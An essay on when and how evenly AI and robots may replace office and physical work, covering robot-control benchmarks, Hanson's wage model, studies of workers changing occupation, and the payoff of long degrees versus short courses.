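The researcher expected that by the end of 2026 models would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person a day. Current systems have reached that level and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This weakens the patient group's claim, especially for software, that AI will fail at many long tasks for at least another decade. Models have also become much better at using a computer since February, so the mid-2028 forecast for the publishing task now looks cautious.

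Even so, the researcher doesn't expect to lose the job when AI can do all three tasks. The tasks are only part of the job, and the researcher would spend more of the day on whatever AI can't yet do. For example, if AI wrote better questions for Epoch's podcast, the staff would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the recording. The researcher expects AI to take over large parts of the present job between 2027 and 2029, followed by a "handful more years" of managing AI systems, dealing with their odd weaknesses and developing ideas before the job ends.

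This is one person's judgement about an unusually flexible job. The researcher can move to new tasks without anyone redesigning the job. A translator paid by the word or a support agent who answers a fixed set of questions has less freedom to change tasks, so AI could help them for less time before replacing them, even if it improved at the same speed in all three occupations.

### Checking, liability, adoption and licensing

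Workers may keep their jobs for some time after AI becomes able to do them, partly because someone has to check the results. A single invented court case, for example, can get a legal brief thrown out. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99 percent of the time, people may still have to check all of its work, since they don't know where the errors are.

The need to check AI's work protects workers more when checking takes nearly as long as doing the work. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write. If AI drafts it, checking takes 20 minutes, and one draft in ten has to be redone from scratch, the analyst spends an average of 26 minutes per report. The firm still needs an analyst, but for less than half the hours. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 56 minutes, and the firm saves only 4 minutes per report.

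Translation may be closer to the second case when the text is difficult or important. Several of the 19 professional translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that AI was intruding on the human checks their work requires. But they were describing how translation ought to work, and a client in a hurry may accept less checking than they would recommend.

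Liability, the question of who pays for a mistake, works much like a cost. It delays replacement until AI is reliable enough, and the change may then come quickly. Suppose a missed error in a contract costs a company $100,000. A lawyer charges $500 for a review and misses an error in 0.4 percent of contracts, so the expected cost is $900. An AI review costs $50 but misses an error in 1 percent of contracts, so the expected cost is $1,050 and the company keeps the lawyer. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5 percent, its expected cost drops to $550, and the company has a reason to switch even though the lawyer still makes fewer mistakes.

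Adoption is also slow because companies keep data in incompatible systems, need to guard against new security risks and have to reorganise their staff. Cheap labour gives them less reason to automate quickly. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), which studies online freelancers in Kenya, argues that the full effects of automation may stay hidden while such workers cost little and AI tools make errors. One freelancer told the researchers that her American employer had found her another role as it moved towards automation.

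New companies can avoid many of these delays by organising themselves around AI from the start. Tawil describes an experiment in which start-ups that received training in uses of AI earned 1.9 times as much revenue as those that didn't. If companies like these win customers from older firms, workers at the older firms could lose their jobs even if their employer never learns to use AI well.

Licensing is the one obstacle that could prevent full replacement instead of only delaying it. Rules in medicine, law and finance restrict which tasks AI may perform, and a government can keep such rules however capable AI becomes. But a rule that a lawyer must approve every contract doesn't set how many lawyers a firm must employ, so the profession could survive with far fewer people.

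## Whether physical work is automated later and more evenly

Many people conclude that physical work will be automated later than office work, because machines have learned to do a great deal of office work while people still do most of the cleaning, stacking and carrying. There was a similar gap in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but a member of IBM's team had to move the pieces for it. Some add that physical work will be automated more evenly, because a robot that can do one physical job will soon be able to do many.

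Physical work could be automated later without being automated more evenly, and vice versa. In Hanson's model, the timing depends on how large an advantage humans have over machines in each job. If that advantage is large in physical jobs, machines will take them over late. If it is about the same size in all physical jobs, machines will take them over close together, because a machine price low enough for one job is nearly low enough for the rest.

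### Why robots have lagged behind software

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. He attributed this difference, now called Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Animals have been getting better at sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. A waiter carrying plates through a crowded room solves a harder computing problem than an accountant does, but with less conscious effort.

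AI can learn such unconscious skills from examples, but it needs enough examples to do so. Language models could learn from the text on the internet, but nobody had kept a comparable record of physical skills, such as how firmly to grip a wet glass.

*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes two projects by Google researchers. In 2022, they used a language model to break a chore into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill. Separate software had to turn "pick up a rag" into movements, which proved to be the harder part of many tasks. A year later they built RT-2, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and directly produces positions for the robot's gripper. They trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Even if each lasted a minute, the total would be about 2,200 hours, roughly what one person works in a year.

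Robots also have to act in time. A lawyer can wait a minute for AI to write a good draft, but a robot that starts to drop a plate has to react immediately. The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could give only one to three commands a second, which is too slow for many tasks.

Practice is also slow for robots. An AI system can attempt thousands of programming problems at once, while a robot learning to fold shirts has to wait for each shirt to settle, and someone may have to unfold it before the next try. Simulations are faster, but simulated cloth and water don't behave exactly like real cloth and water.

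Finally, machines take time to build. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, point out that robots and assembly equipment aren't doubling in capability every six months, and that manufacturing construction projects worth over $100 million take 25.6 months on average. A software company can give every customer a better AI model within days, but a robot maker that designs a better hand has to manufacture one for every robot.

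### Whether better AI would close the gap

A common objection is that intelligence now limits robots more than hardware does. A person steering a robot arm by remote control can do many chores that the arm can't do by itself, so the motors and joints must be good enough for those chores. If this is generally true, AI that can replace office workers would soon make robots much more useful too, and physical work might be automated a few years after office work instead of a few decades after.

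Events in autumn 2026 support this objection. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September as a general model for work on computers. Williams reports that an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. By the fifth attempt, the painting was remarkably good. Earlier language models mostly gave robots high-level instructions, but Astra could specify where to move the gripper.

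A test by the robotics company XDOF separates the effect of the AI from that of the hardware more clearly. It uses six identical workstations, each with two robot arms, and repeats each of 16 tasks thirty times. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had managed before in this test. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts. The arms were the same type throughout, so the improvement came from the AI.

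The wider trend is similar. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot-control benchmarks into one index, which measures progress by the odds that the best system outscores π0, the leading system of October 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks. General language models now hold the top two places, while models built only for robots are still improving at the earlier pace.

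General intelligence explains only part of this. Language models that are better at coding are usually better at controlling robots, but the newest leading models control robots far better than their coding scores predict. Playground suggests that AI companies may have begun training their models specifically for robots. If so, further progress depends partly on how much effort the companies put into robotics, and models that get much better at skilled work such as law won't necessarily get good at physical work such as laundry.

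Speed and cost are bigger obstacles. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model succeeds about one time in ten. Playground estimates that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in AI fees. Suppose a person earning $20 an hour could do the same task in three minutes, for $1. If progress continues at the pace since September, Playground projects that in a year the robot will need about three minutes and $12 per completed task, just because it will fail less often. If AI prices also halve every six months, the cost drops to about $3. The robot would then be as fast as the person but still cost about three times as much, not counting the price of the robot itself.

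Researchers disagree about whether models of this kind will ever steer robots in everyday work. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could plausibly handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton considers Astra too slow to react to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on board, so a robot that lost its internet connection would need a smaller model.

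But large models can speed up robotics without controlling robots directly. Williams expects engineers to use them to create simulations and training data for smaller, faster models. Google has started using its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training data for robots and analyse why they fail, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

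Manufacturing limits how fast robots can take over physical work, and better AI can't remove that limit quickly. Makers shipped roughly 15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If they doubled production every year, they would have built a total of ten million by 2034, or by 2031 if they tripled it. The United States alone has over 13 million people in transport and material-moving jobs. This comparison somewhat understates how much work robots could do, because a robot that works day and night can replace more than one person, and many jobs don't need a humanoid. Factories installed over half a million other kinds of industrial robots in 2024.

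Some robots are already cheap. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 humanoid in 2024 at $16,000, less than an American warehouse worker earns in a year. But each of its arms can lift only two or three kilograms, so many warehouse jobs would need a stronger and more expensive machine.

Physical work is still likely to be automated later than office work, but the delay may be years instead of decades. Its length will increasingly depend on how fast companies can build robots and make them cheap to run.

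### Why one robot might do many jobs

Automating a physical job used to require a special machine. Suppose 500 people do a job, and a machine would save employers $10,000 a year per worker, or $5 million in total. If the machine costs $50 million to develop, it would take ten years to pay for itself, and probably nobody will build it. If a company can instead adapt a general robot for $500,000, the savings would cover the cost in about five weeks. Companies therefore build special machines for large occupations first and may never build them for small ones, but they could adapt general robots to both at about the same time.

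Robots can also share what they learn. Google DeepMind wants one AI system to run every kind of robot. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the company's Gemini Robotics 2 models can adapt to a new machine in a few hours. The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, works with a five-fingered humanoid hand and a two-fingered gripper. A warehouse robot could use a skill that a factory robot learned, such as untangling parts in a crowded bin.

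However, one general AI model also serves many office jobs, so shared training doesn't explain why physical work would be automated more evenly than office work. The better argument is that almost any healthy adult can learn to pick orders, clean hotel rooms or stack shelves within weeks, so a robot with an adult's ordinary physical skills could presumably learn all these jobs too. Office jobs range from data entry, which may take weeks to learn, to patent law, which may take a decade.

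Workers' output also varies less in simple jobs. The psychologists John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch reported in 1990 that the standard deviation of workers' output was about 19 percent of the average in simple jobs and 48 percent in complex ones. Suppose everyone in a job earns the same, and a machine's output per dollar doubles every two years. The machine would then go from matching a slow worker (one standard deviation below average) to matching a fast one (one above) in about one year in a simple job and about three years in a complex one. An order picker who is faster than most colleagues would therefore have little extra time before the machine caught up, and less than an unusually good lawyer would have.

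This argument applies to simple jobs, including office work such as data entry, but not to complex physical work such as surgery. It also assumes that tasks easy for people are easy for robots, which Moravec's paradox gives reason to doubt. Folding towels and carrying boxes are both easy for an adult, but folding towels is harder for a robot because towels, unlike boxes, change shape when touched.

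### How evenness affects wages

Hanson gives an example that lets us calculate how much evenness matters. In it, machines go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent, while the price of computers halves every two years and output per person grows by about 22 percent a year. People's advantage over computers is three times as large at the end of this stretch as at the start. For instance, if people were twice as productive as computers in the job a quarter of the way along the line of jobs, they would be six times as productive in the job three quarters of the way along. Hanson finds that this shift would take only four years.

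His two equations for the wage also show what happens to pay. Let A be the ratio between human advantage at the end of the stretch and at the start, and let T be the number of years it takes:

1. The wage is proportional to output per person multiplied by the share of jobs that people hold. That share falls from 75 to 25 percent, so it shrinks to a third. Wages therefore change by a factor of 1.225^T / 3.
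2. The wage is also proportional to human advantage at the border multiplied by the price of a computer. Human advantage rises by a factor of A, and the price halves every two years, so wages change by a factor of A × 2^(−T/2).
3. Both factors describe the same wage, so they must be equal. Solving for T gives:

T = ln(3A) / 0.55

The 0.55 is the sum of 0.203 for growth in output and 0.347 for the falling price of computers. Hanson's threefold difference gives ln(9), or 2.2, so T is four years. Output per person grows 2.25-fold in that time, and dividing by three leaves wages at 75 percent of their earlier level.

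The table extends his example to other differences in human advantage:

| Difference in human advantage | Years for machines to go from 25% to 75% of jobs | Growth in output per person | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 2.3 | 1.6-fold | Down 47% |
| 3-fold (Hanson's example) | 4.0 | 2.25-fold | Down 25% |
| 6.5-fold | 5.4 | 3-fold | No change |
| 10-fold | 6.2 | 3.5-fold | Up 17% |

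People lose the same share of jobs in every row. Wages differ only because the economy has more time to grow when the jobs are less alike. If robots can do nearly all physical jobs about equally well, machines would go from doing a quarter of the work to three quarters of it in just over two years, and physical workers' pay would almost halve.

The calculation holds growth fixed, although faster automation would probably raise it. If output per person grew by 50 percent a year in the 1.2-fold case, wages would fall by 33 percent instead of 47 percent. Even the 22 percent growth in Hanson's example is roughly ten times the usual rate in rich countries.

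The example is also only an analogy for physical work, because Hanson's line contains every job in the economy. Spending on physical work might not keep pace with output, and workers could move to or from other jobs. Robots' bodies may also get cheaper more slowly than computers. If their cost halved every five years and growth stayed at 22 percent a year, the threefold case would take 6.4 years and wages would end 23 percent higher. But slower progress in machines would probably mean slower growth. With growth of 10 percent a year, the change would take 9.4 years and wages would end 18 percent lower.

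The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what physical workers will earn. But in all these versions, for given growth and machine prices, workers do worse the more similar their jobs are in how hard they are for a robot to do.

### How uneven robots' abilities are

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) illustrates how much robots' abilities still vary. It tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks with a simulated Unitree G1. For each task, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. The model then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

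GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every attempt, and Astra also succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. On the other six tasks, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts. All the models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none got all the laundry into the washing machine. An adult could load a dishwasher or fit parts on a conveyor without training.

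A robot's success rate can differ greatly between similar tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports Google's own figures for the model released in July 2026. A humanoid with dexterous hands succeeded 92 percent of the time at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36 percent at screwing one in. With different hands, it picked up objects from a shelf 76 percent of the time and from the floor 46 percent, and a hotel or hospital would need a robot that could do both.

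General language models and models built for robots also have different weaknesses. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which language models were better at following instructions and judging space, but all four lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. It lifted the pot easily after the testers told it to hold the handles. Simple advice may therefore fix some weaknesses, but others require better robot hands or faster control.

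Google DeepMind's newest robot model, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced on 10 November, shows how quickly some gaps can close. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives results for three tasks on which an earlier model had done badly:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
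| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The earlier model failed completely at both the toolbox and the dustpan, so nobody could have predicted from its scores which task would soon be nearly solved. Playground found a similar jump in precision tasks, which showed no measurable progress in the year to August 2026 and then improved rapidly over the next three months.

How evenly machines take over physical work depends on the pace of progress as well as on the tasks. On the hardest real-robot tasks, the best language model now succeeds one time in ten. Playground expects it to succeed nine times in ten within a year if the recent pace continues. At the slower pace of the last two years, it would succeed only about a quarter of the time by then. That would triple its odds of success, and reaching nine in ten takes four such triplings, or about four years at the slower pace. The hardest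 tasks would therefore trail tasks that robots can already do nine times in ten by about one year at the recent pace and four at the slower one. Rapid progress can make automation fairly even although the tasks are very different.

### From a successful trial to a replaced worker

Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoid robots from the American company Apptronik picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. They succeeded 96 percent of the time.

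Whether a 96 percent success rate is enough depends on how long each mistake takes to fix. Suppose a robot handles 1,000 brackets in an eight-hour shift and gets 40 wrong. If a person needs two minutes to correct each mistake, that is 80 minutes per shift, and one person could look after six robots. If each mistake holds up the line and takes ten minutes to fix, the corrections take almost seven hours, and the robot saves little labour.

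Mercedes-Benz may not save anything yet. The trial is a proof of concept, and 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long each one took or how fast the line moved. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time at a third of a worker's speed would be much less useful than one that keeps up.

The trial is more encouraging about how easily robots can learn a new job. In *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, 宋 (2026) reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had greatly improved the model's performance, and that little of the improvement was lost on the real production line. If a few weeks are usually enough, a company that has automated bracket sorting could soon try packing, labelling and loading. But these jobs resemble each other, and a production line is much more orderly than a kitchen.

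### Order picking, driving, plumbing and care

Order picking is probably the easiest of these four jobs for robots to take over. Warehouses have flat floors and good lighting, and their owners can rearrange them to suit the machines. A dropped packet of socks costs almost nothing, and a company with hundreds of similar warehouses can use the same system in all of them. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, but most of these robots carried shelves or parcels across the floor, while people still did much of the picking by hand. Picking requires gripping thousands of different objects, the kind of skill that has been improving fastest. Amazon's plan to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs depends on automating picking.

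Driving needs no hands, and cars already have motors and steering that a computer can control, but automating it still took a long time. In a desert race organised by the US military in 2004, the best driverless vehicle covered about seven miles of a 142-mile course. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was giving several hundred thousand paid rides a week, but in only five American metropolitan areas. A mistake can kill someone, so a company needs permission and careful testing in each new place, and snow or unusual road layouts can delay it further. Taxi drivers in Phoenix have therefore faced much more competition from driverless cars than those in Boston.

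A robot plumber would have to work in a different building every day, climb stairs, and reach cramped spaces behind boilers or under floors. It might find corroded pipes or unusual earlier repairs. It would also have to tighten fittings enough to prevent leaks without breaking them, since either mistake can ruin the ceiling below. But AI could affect plumbers' pay long before robots can do the work. If it can identify a fault from a video and guide a less experienced person through the repair, more people could compete for plumbers' jobs, as in Althoff and Reichardt's model of simplification.

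Care work is harder for a robot than order picking, though both often take little formal training. It is closer in difficulty to plumbing, and in some ways harder. Someone who helps a frail person out of bed has to support most of the person's weight, notice pain or fear, and adjust at once if the person slips. Homes are cluttered, and the person may refuse a machine's help. Dropping one parcel in a hundred might be acceptable in a warehouse, but that error rate would be unacceptable with hospital patients. Because carers are paid little, employers also have less reason to buy an expensive machine, although a shortage of carers could change that.

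Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* also states that "No single robot fits every task". Its example is a wheeled robot that does well indoors and a humanoid that may do better on uneven ground. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) says that moving skills from one robot body to another is still "incredibly difficult". Google's shared models are meant to solve this problem. If they do, different bodies will be less of an obstacle to shared training, but manufacturers will still have to build each kind.

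Machines will therefore probably take over physical work in groups of similar jobs. Order picking, packing, parts sorting and some shelf stocking mostly involve moving objects around indoors, at sites the employer controls. Humans may have a similar advantage over machines in all of these jobs, so the upper rows of the wage table are more relevant to these workers, and a picker who moves into packing may gain only a year or two. The difference between picking and care or plumbing is probably much larger. If robots trained in warehouses start doing paid work in hotels, hospitals and homes after only a few weeks of extra training, that would be an early sign that the groups are wider than this.

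## What the order of events means for people changing jobs

A bookkeeper who loses a job to AI and goes to work in a warehouse may have found safe work for decades, or only until the warehouse buys robots. The value of a move depends on what machines take over next, so each order of events would affect workers differently:

| Order of events | What workers face | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps a skilled group for many years | Most stay in the occupation and do different tasks | Record number of software developers, though growth has slowed |
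| AI replaces beginners and helps their seniors | Newcomers have to start elsewhere | Young workers' employment in exposed jobs has fallen 19 percent behind, but senior pay has hardly risen |
| AI replaces most office workers, and robots come decades later | Office workers move into physical work if they can | Possible in several models, not yet visible in employment data |
| Robots follow within a few years | Some people have to change occupation twice | Fast progress in robot control since September 2026, but few robots at work |

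A senior accountant may be in the first row while a graduate applying for a job in the same office is in the second.

### Why the easiest moves often lead to threatened jobs

People tend to move to jobs that use the skills they already have. A data analyst can become a market researcher without starting again, but AI that can do the analyst's work can probably do much of the market researcher's too. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, estimates what this costs workers in three steps:

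1. Fan places 306 occupations on scales of cognitive, manual and interpersonal skill, using about 200 measures from the O\*NET database. The closer two occupations are, the more easily people can move between them.
2. ChatGPT judged whether generative AI could do each of 19,200 tasks without human help, and whether older machines and software could. It thought AI could do about a third of them. The share was 86 percent for economists, 28 percent for chief executives and 8 percent for licensed practical nurses.
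3. Fan estimates how readily people change occupation from what happened between 1980 and 2000, when automation lowered pay in some jobs much more than in others.

Older automation was concentrated in jobs that rely on manual skill, while AI is concentrated in jobs that rely on cognitive skill. People rarely move between these two kinds of jobs. When an occupation's relative pay rises by 1 percent, it attracts about 4.8 percent more workers from jobs that use the same cognitive skills, but only about 1.1 percent more from jobs that use different skills.

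When demand for an occupation falls, employment drops if workers can easily leave for better jobs, and pay drops if they can't. Fan finds that the percentage fall in pay is between 20 and 50 percent of the percentage fall in demand. It is about 35 percent for the occupations most exposed to AI, so a 30 percent fall in demand would lower their pay by roughly 10 percent.

Changing occupation makes up for only a small part of such losses. Suppose pay in a $60,000 occupation falls by a third relative to other jobs, to $40,000. Fan's estimates imply that manual workers affected by older automation would recover 20 percent of this loss by changing occupation, and cognitive workers affected by AI about 27 percent. On average, the cognitive workers would then be as well off as if they earned about $45,000.

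The often-quoted 20 percent therefore comes from factory automation, and office workers' prospects are slightly better. In a standard model where all moves are equally easy, factory workers recover 30 percent of their loss, which still leaves most of it in place.

Fan measures losses relative to other workers. If AI also raised average pay by a third, the office workers in the example would be about as well off as before. Fan also assumes that AI lowers pay in exposed jobs as much as older automation did, which nobody can check yet, and leaves out any period when AI helps workers before replacing them.

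The speed of automation matters more than the long-run figures suggest. Automation has spread gradually since 1985, and changes in employment have absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand. Fan simulates AI reaching the same scale as that earlier automation by 2030. In the simulation, changes in employment at first absorb less than a third of the shift, so pay in exposed occupations drops sharply and recovers over the following decades. A worker aged 50 in 2030 would retire before much of that recovery.

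Data on actual moves also suggest that many people go from one shrinking occupation to another. *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap* (Song, Brand and colleagues, 2026) found that American workers in declining occupations with high AI exposure were 5.2 times as likely to move to another declining occupation as to a growing one. Nearly 70 percent of them moved down or sideways, though a sideways move isn't necessarily a loss. But the researchers date the restructuring from 2018, years before most firms used language models, so the results are better evidence of how people leave declining jobs than of what AI has done to them.

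Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, are more optimistic. In the simplest version of their model, better machines make an occupation's work cheaper, and its pay changes relative to other occupations as follows:

percentage change in relative pay ≈ (σ − ψ) / (σ + κ − 1) × percentage change in relative cost

Here σ measures how easily machines replace the occupation's workers, ψ is the elasticity of demand for what they produce, and κ measures how readily people change occupation. With σ = 3, ψ = 1 and a 10 percent fall in cost, relative pay falls by 5.7 percent if few people can move (κ = 1.5) and by 3.3 percent if many can (κ = 4). If demand is very elastic (ψ = 4), relative pay rises even though machines replace workers easily.

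When Carpena and Galle simulate the spread of language models, real pay rises in every occupation, though least among scientific technicians and in administrative services. Their result differs from Fan's partly because they count the gains from cheaper production, which Fan leaves out. They also estimate that older workers generally move less readily than younger ones, so large losses among people in their fifties can be missed in an average. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) points out that the harm from losing a job to a robot can last well beyond the first shock.

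### From office work to physical work

For many office workers, the jobs least exposed to AI are physical ones. In Kording and Marinescu's model, displaced office workers can move into these jobs freely, but Fan's estimates suggest that most would find the move difficult.

If few office workers can move into physical jobs, office workers bear most of the loss and physical workers gain. Fan finds that in the occupations least exposed to AI, 40 to 45 percent of a relative rise in demand goes into higher pay, because displaced office workers can't easily compete for the jobs. Physical workers share the loss if many office workers can move. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers have office jobs and 40 have physical jobs, and six of the 60 switch. The physical workforce grows by 15 percent. With the elasticity of labour demand that Fan uses, 1.34, physical pay falls by about 10 percent unless demand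 for physical work also grows.

People changing jobs would probably crowd into order picking, cleaning and other jobs that are quick to learn, putting the most downward pressure on pay where it is already low. Electricians might benefit from richer customers for years before many newcomers qualified.

Pay for physical work also depends on whether customers still want in-person services once virtual ones are cheap. If patients are happy with an AI doctor on a screen, clinics need fewer receptionists and nurses as well as fewer doctors. Körding and Marinescu argue that researchers could and should measure how easily people replace one kind of service with the other.

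The jobs that are quickest to learn, such as order picking, may also be among the first that robots take over. Someone who leaves an office at 45 for a warehouse and loses that job at 50 has to start again at an age when changing jobs is harder, with little new experience that other employers want. Training longer for a trade such as plumbing, which robots will probably take over later, could be safer. But a trade would not protect workers for long if better AI speeds up robotics as much as one reader of Kording's post thinks it could.

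### Who gains as the content of a job changes

Many people may never need to change occupation, because AI will take over some of their tasks and leave them to do the others. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) studies who gains and who loses when this happens. In their model, every worker is better at some tasks than at others, and a job requires its holder to do all its tasks. When a machine takes over one task, workers spend more time on the rest. People who were best at the automated task lose their advantage, and those who were better at the other tasks gain.

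In this invented example, a clerk spends half the day on records and half with customers. Following a simplified form of the model's wage equation, hourly pay is the square root of the clerk's skill at records multiplied by the clerk's skill with customers. Four clerks earn $24 an hour. Three of them have a skill of 32 at records and 18 with customers, and the fourth has the reverse. Then AI takes over the records, and pay depends only on skill with customers:

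| Workers | Before | After | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clerks who are better at records | $24 | $20 in another job (they would get $18 if they stayed) | Down 17% |
| One clerk who is better with customers | $24 | $32 | Up 33% |
| Three newcomers who are good with customers but poor at records | $20 in another job | $32 as clerks | Up 60% |

Average pay in the occupation rises by a third, from $24 to $32, but the four original clerks earn 4 percent less on average than before. Anyone who looked only at the occupation's pay would conclude that AI had helped clerks.

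To estimate such effects for the United States, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 tasks into 38 types and used a language model to estimate how much time each occupation spends on each type. They inferred people's skills from their pay and job choices in a survey that began in 1979. For instance, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, the engineering wage shows how well that person codes, and the economist's wage then shows how well they write.

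They then simulated fully automating the processing and analysis of records. Average pay rose most in some of the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but workers who already held those jobs lost on average. Those who left lost most, those who stayed tended to gain, and newcomers gained most. The lawyers who gained were typically good at communicating and negotiating, while those who specialised in documents lost.

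A worker can therefore learn more about a job by asking which of its tasks AI is likely to take over, and who is best at the rest, than by looking at the occupation's exposure score. The model probably overstates the newcomers' gains, because it ignores the expense and difficulty of moving between occupations. It also holds prices fixed and assumes that nobody learns new skills, so Freund and Mann consider the results relevant to the three to five years after a change. The clerks who gain, like Anna in the insurance office, are safe only until AI can do the rest of the job.

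### When a long degree pays

A profession that is in demand now may not be in ten years. Whether a long degree for it makes sense depends on how many years of higher pay remain after graduation:

net gain = extra pay per year × years of work before demand disappears − cost of the course

Take someone who earns $40,000 a year. A four-year degree costs $15,000 a year in fees, or $220,000 in total once lost pay is included, and leads to a job paying $90,000. A one-year course costs $10,000 in fees, or $50,000 with lost pay, and leads to a job paying $60,000. When demand for either job disappears, pay goes back to $40,000. Leaving out tax and interest, the net gains are:

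| Demand disappears after | Four-year degree | One-year course |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −$170,000 | +$30,000 |
| 10 years | +$80,000 | +$130,000 |
| 15 years | +$330,000 | +$230,000 |
| 30 years | +$1,080,000 | +$530,000 |

If demand lasts only ten years from today, the long degree still pays for itself, but the short course pays more. The degree pays more if demand lasts about twelve years or longer. Including interest in the comparison would favour the short course, since it costs less and the higher pay starts sooner.

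The degree can beat the short course if it keeps some of its value after demand for the job disappears. If demand disappears after ten years, but what the graduate learned is still worth an extra $10,000 a year in other jobs for the next twenty, the degree's net gain rises from $80,000 to $280,000. An extra $2,500 a year would be enough for the degree to match the short course. A long degree that prepares people for several occupations is therefore much safer than one that leads to a single job.

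Nobody knows how long demand will last. If five years and thirty years are equally likely, the average gain is $455,000 from the degree and $280,000 from the short course. But the degree also carries an even chance of losing $170,000, which may be too much for someone who has to borrow. If weak junior hiring means a fifth of graduates never get a job in the profession, the degree's average gain in the ten-year case drops from $80,000 to $20,000.

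In Althoff and Reichardt's model, engineering, mechanics and architecture gain value as AI advances, while law, political science and philosophy become less valuable, because verbal skills lose the most value and manual and mathematical skills hold up better. Engineers' relative pay still falls in the model, partly because less qualified newcomers bring the average down. The ranking of subjects depends on AI models' ratings of what AI will be able to do, so it is a weak reason to choose a degree one would otherwise avoid.

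Schools could make the problem worse. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, argues that AI makes some skills both easier to teach and easier to replace. Programming is the main example, since AI tutors help students learn to code while AI assistants write more of the routine code. Peterson compares a naive planner, who assumes that skills will keep their present value, with an informed one, who foresees how AI will change wages. If both start by giving programming 500 of 1,000 teaching hours, the naive planner raises this to 600 as AI improves, because students learn more per hour, while the informed planner cuts it to 400. By Peterson's measure, the mismatch is 20 percent of teaching time, and it grows as AI improves further.

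The direction of this result follows from Peterson's assumption that the loss of value at work outweighs the gain in teaching. Some evidence suggests that AI affects the same skills in both ways. Twenty educators rated how much AI would help to teach different skills, and Peterson compared their ratings with an AI-generated ranking of the skills most at risk. Across 90 skills, the two were moderately correlated (0.38). Skills with clear procedures and checkable answers tended to score high on both.

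Schools may still have reason to teach programming. In an extension of the model, AI reduces the value of middling skill the most, so students do better with either basic coding literacy or advanced training. Peterson also warns that if AI removes the struggle from learning, students may develop less persistence, which schools rarely measure but employers value.

### Training future experts when firms hire few beginners

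As in Ide's model, routine work helps to pay for beginners' training. Suppose a junior lawyer earns $80,000 a year, uses $10,000 of a partner's time and produces routine work worth $70,000. The firm loses $20,000 a year on the junior and hopes to recover it later. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the junior's work is worth only that much to the firm, and the annual loss rises to $85,000. Firms may still need senior lawyers in ten years, but each would rather hire them from a rival than pay to train them.

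The resulting shortage would take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical profession with 1,000 senior members, 40 retire each year and 40 juniors who have finished ten years of training replace them. If firms start hiring a fifth fewer juniors, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years and then falls by eight a year. Fifteen years after the cut there are still 960 seniors, and the number reaches 800 only after 35 years.

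Once a shortage of senior workers became obvious, training enough people to end it would take another decade. By then, AI might have learned to do senior work, in which case the shortage would hardly matter.

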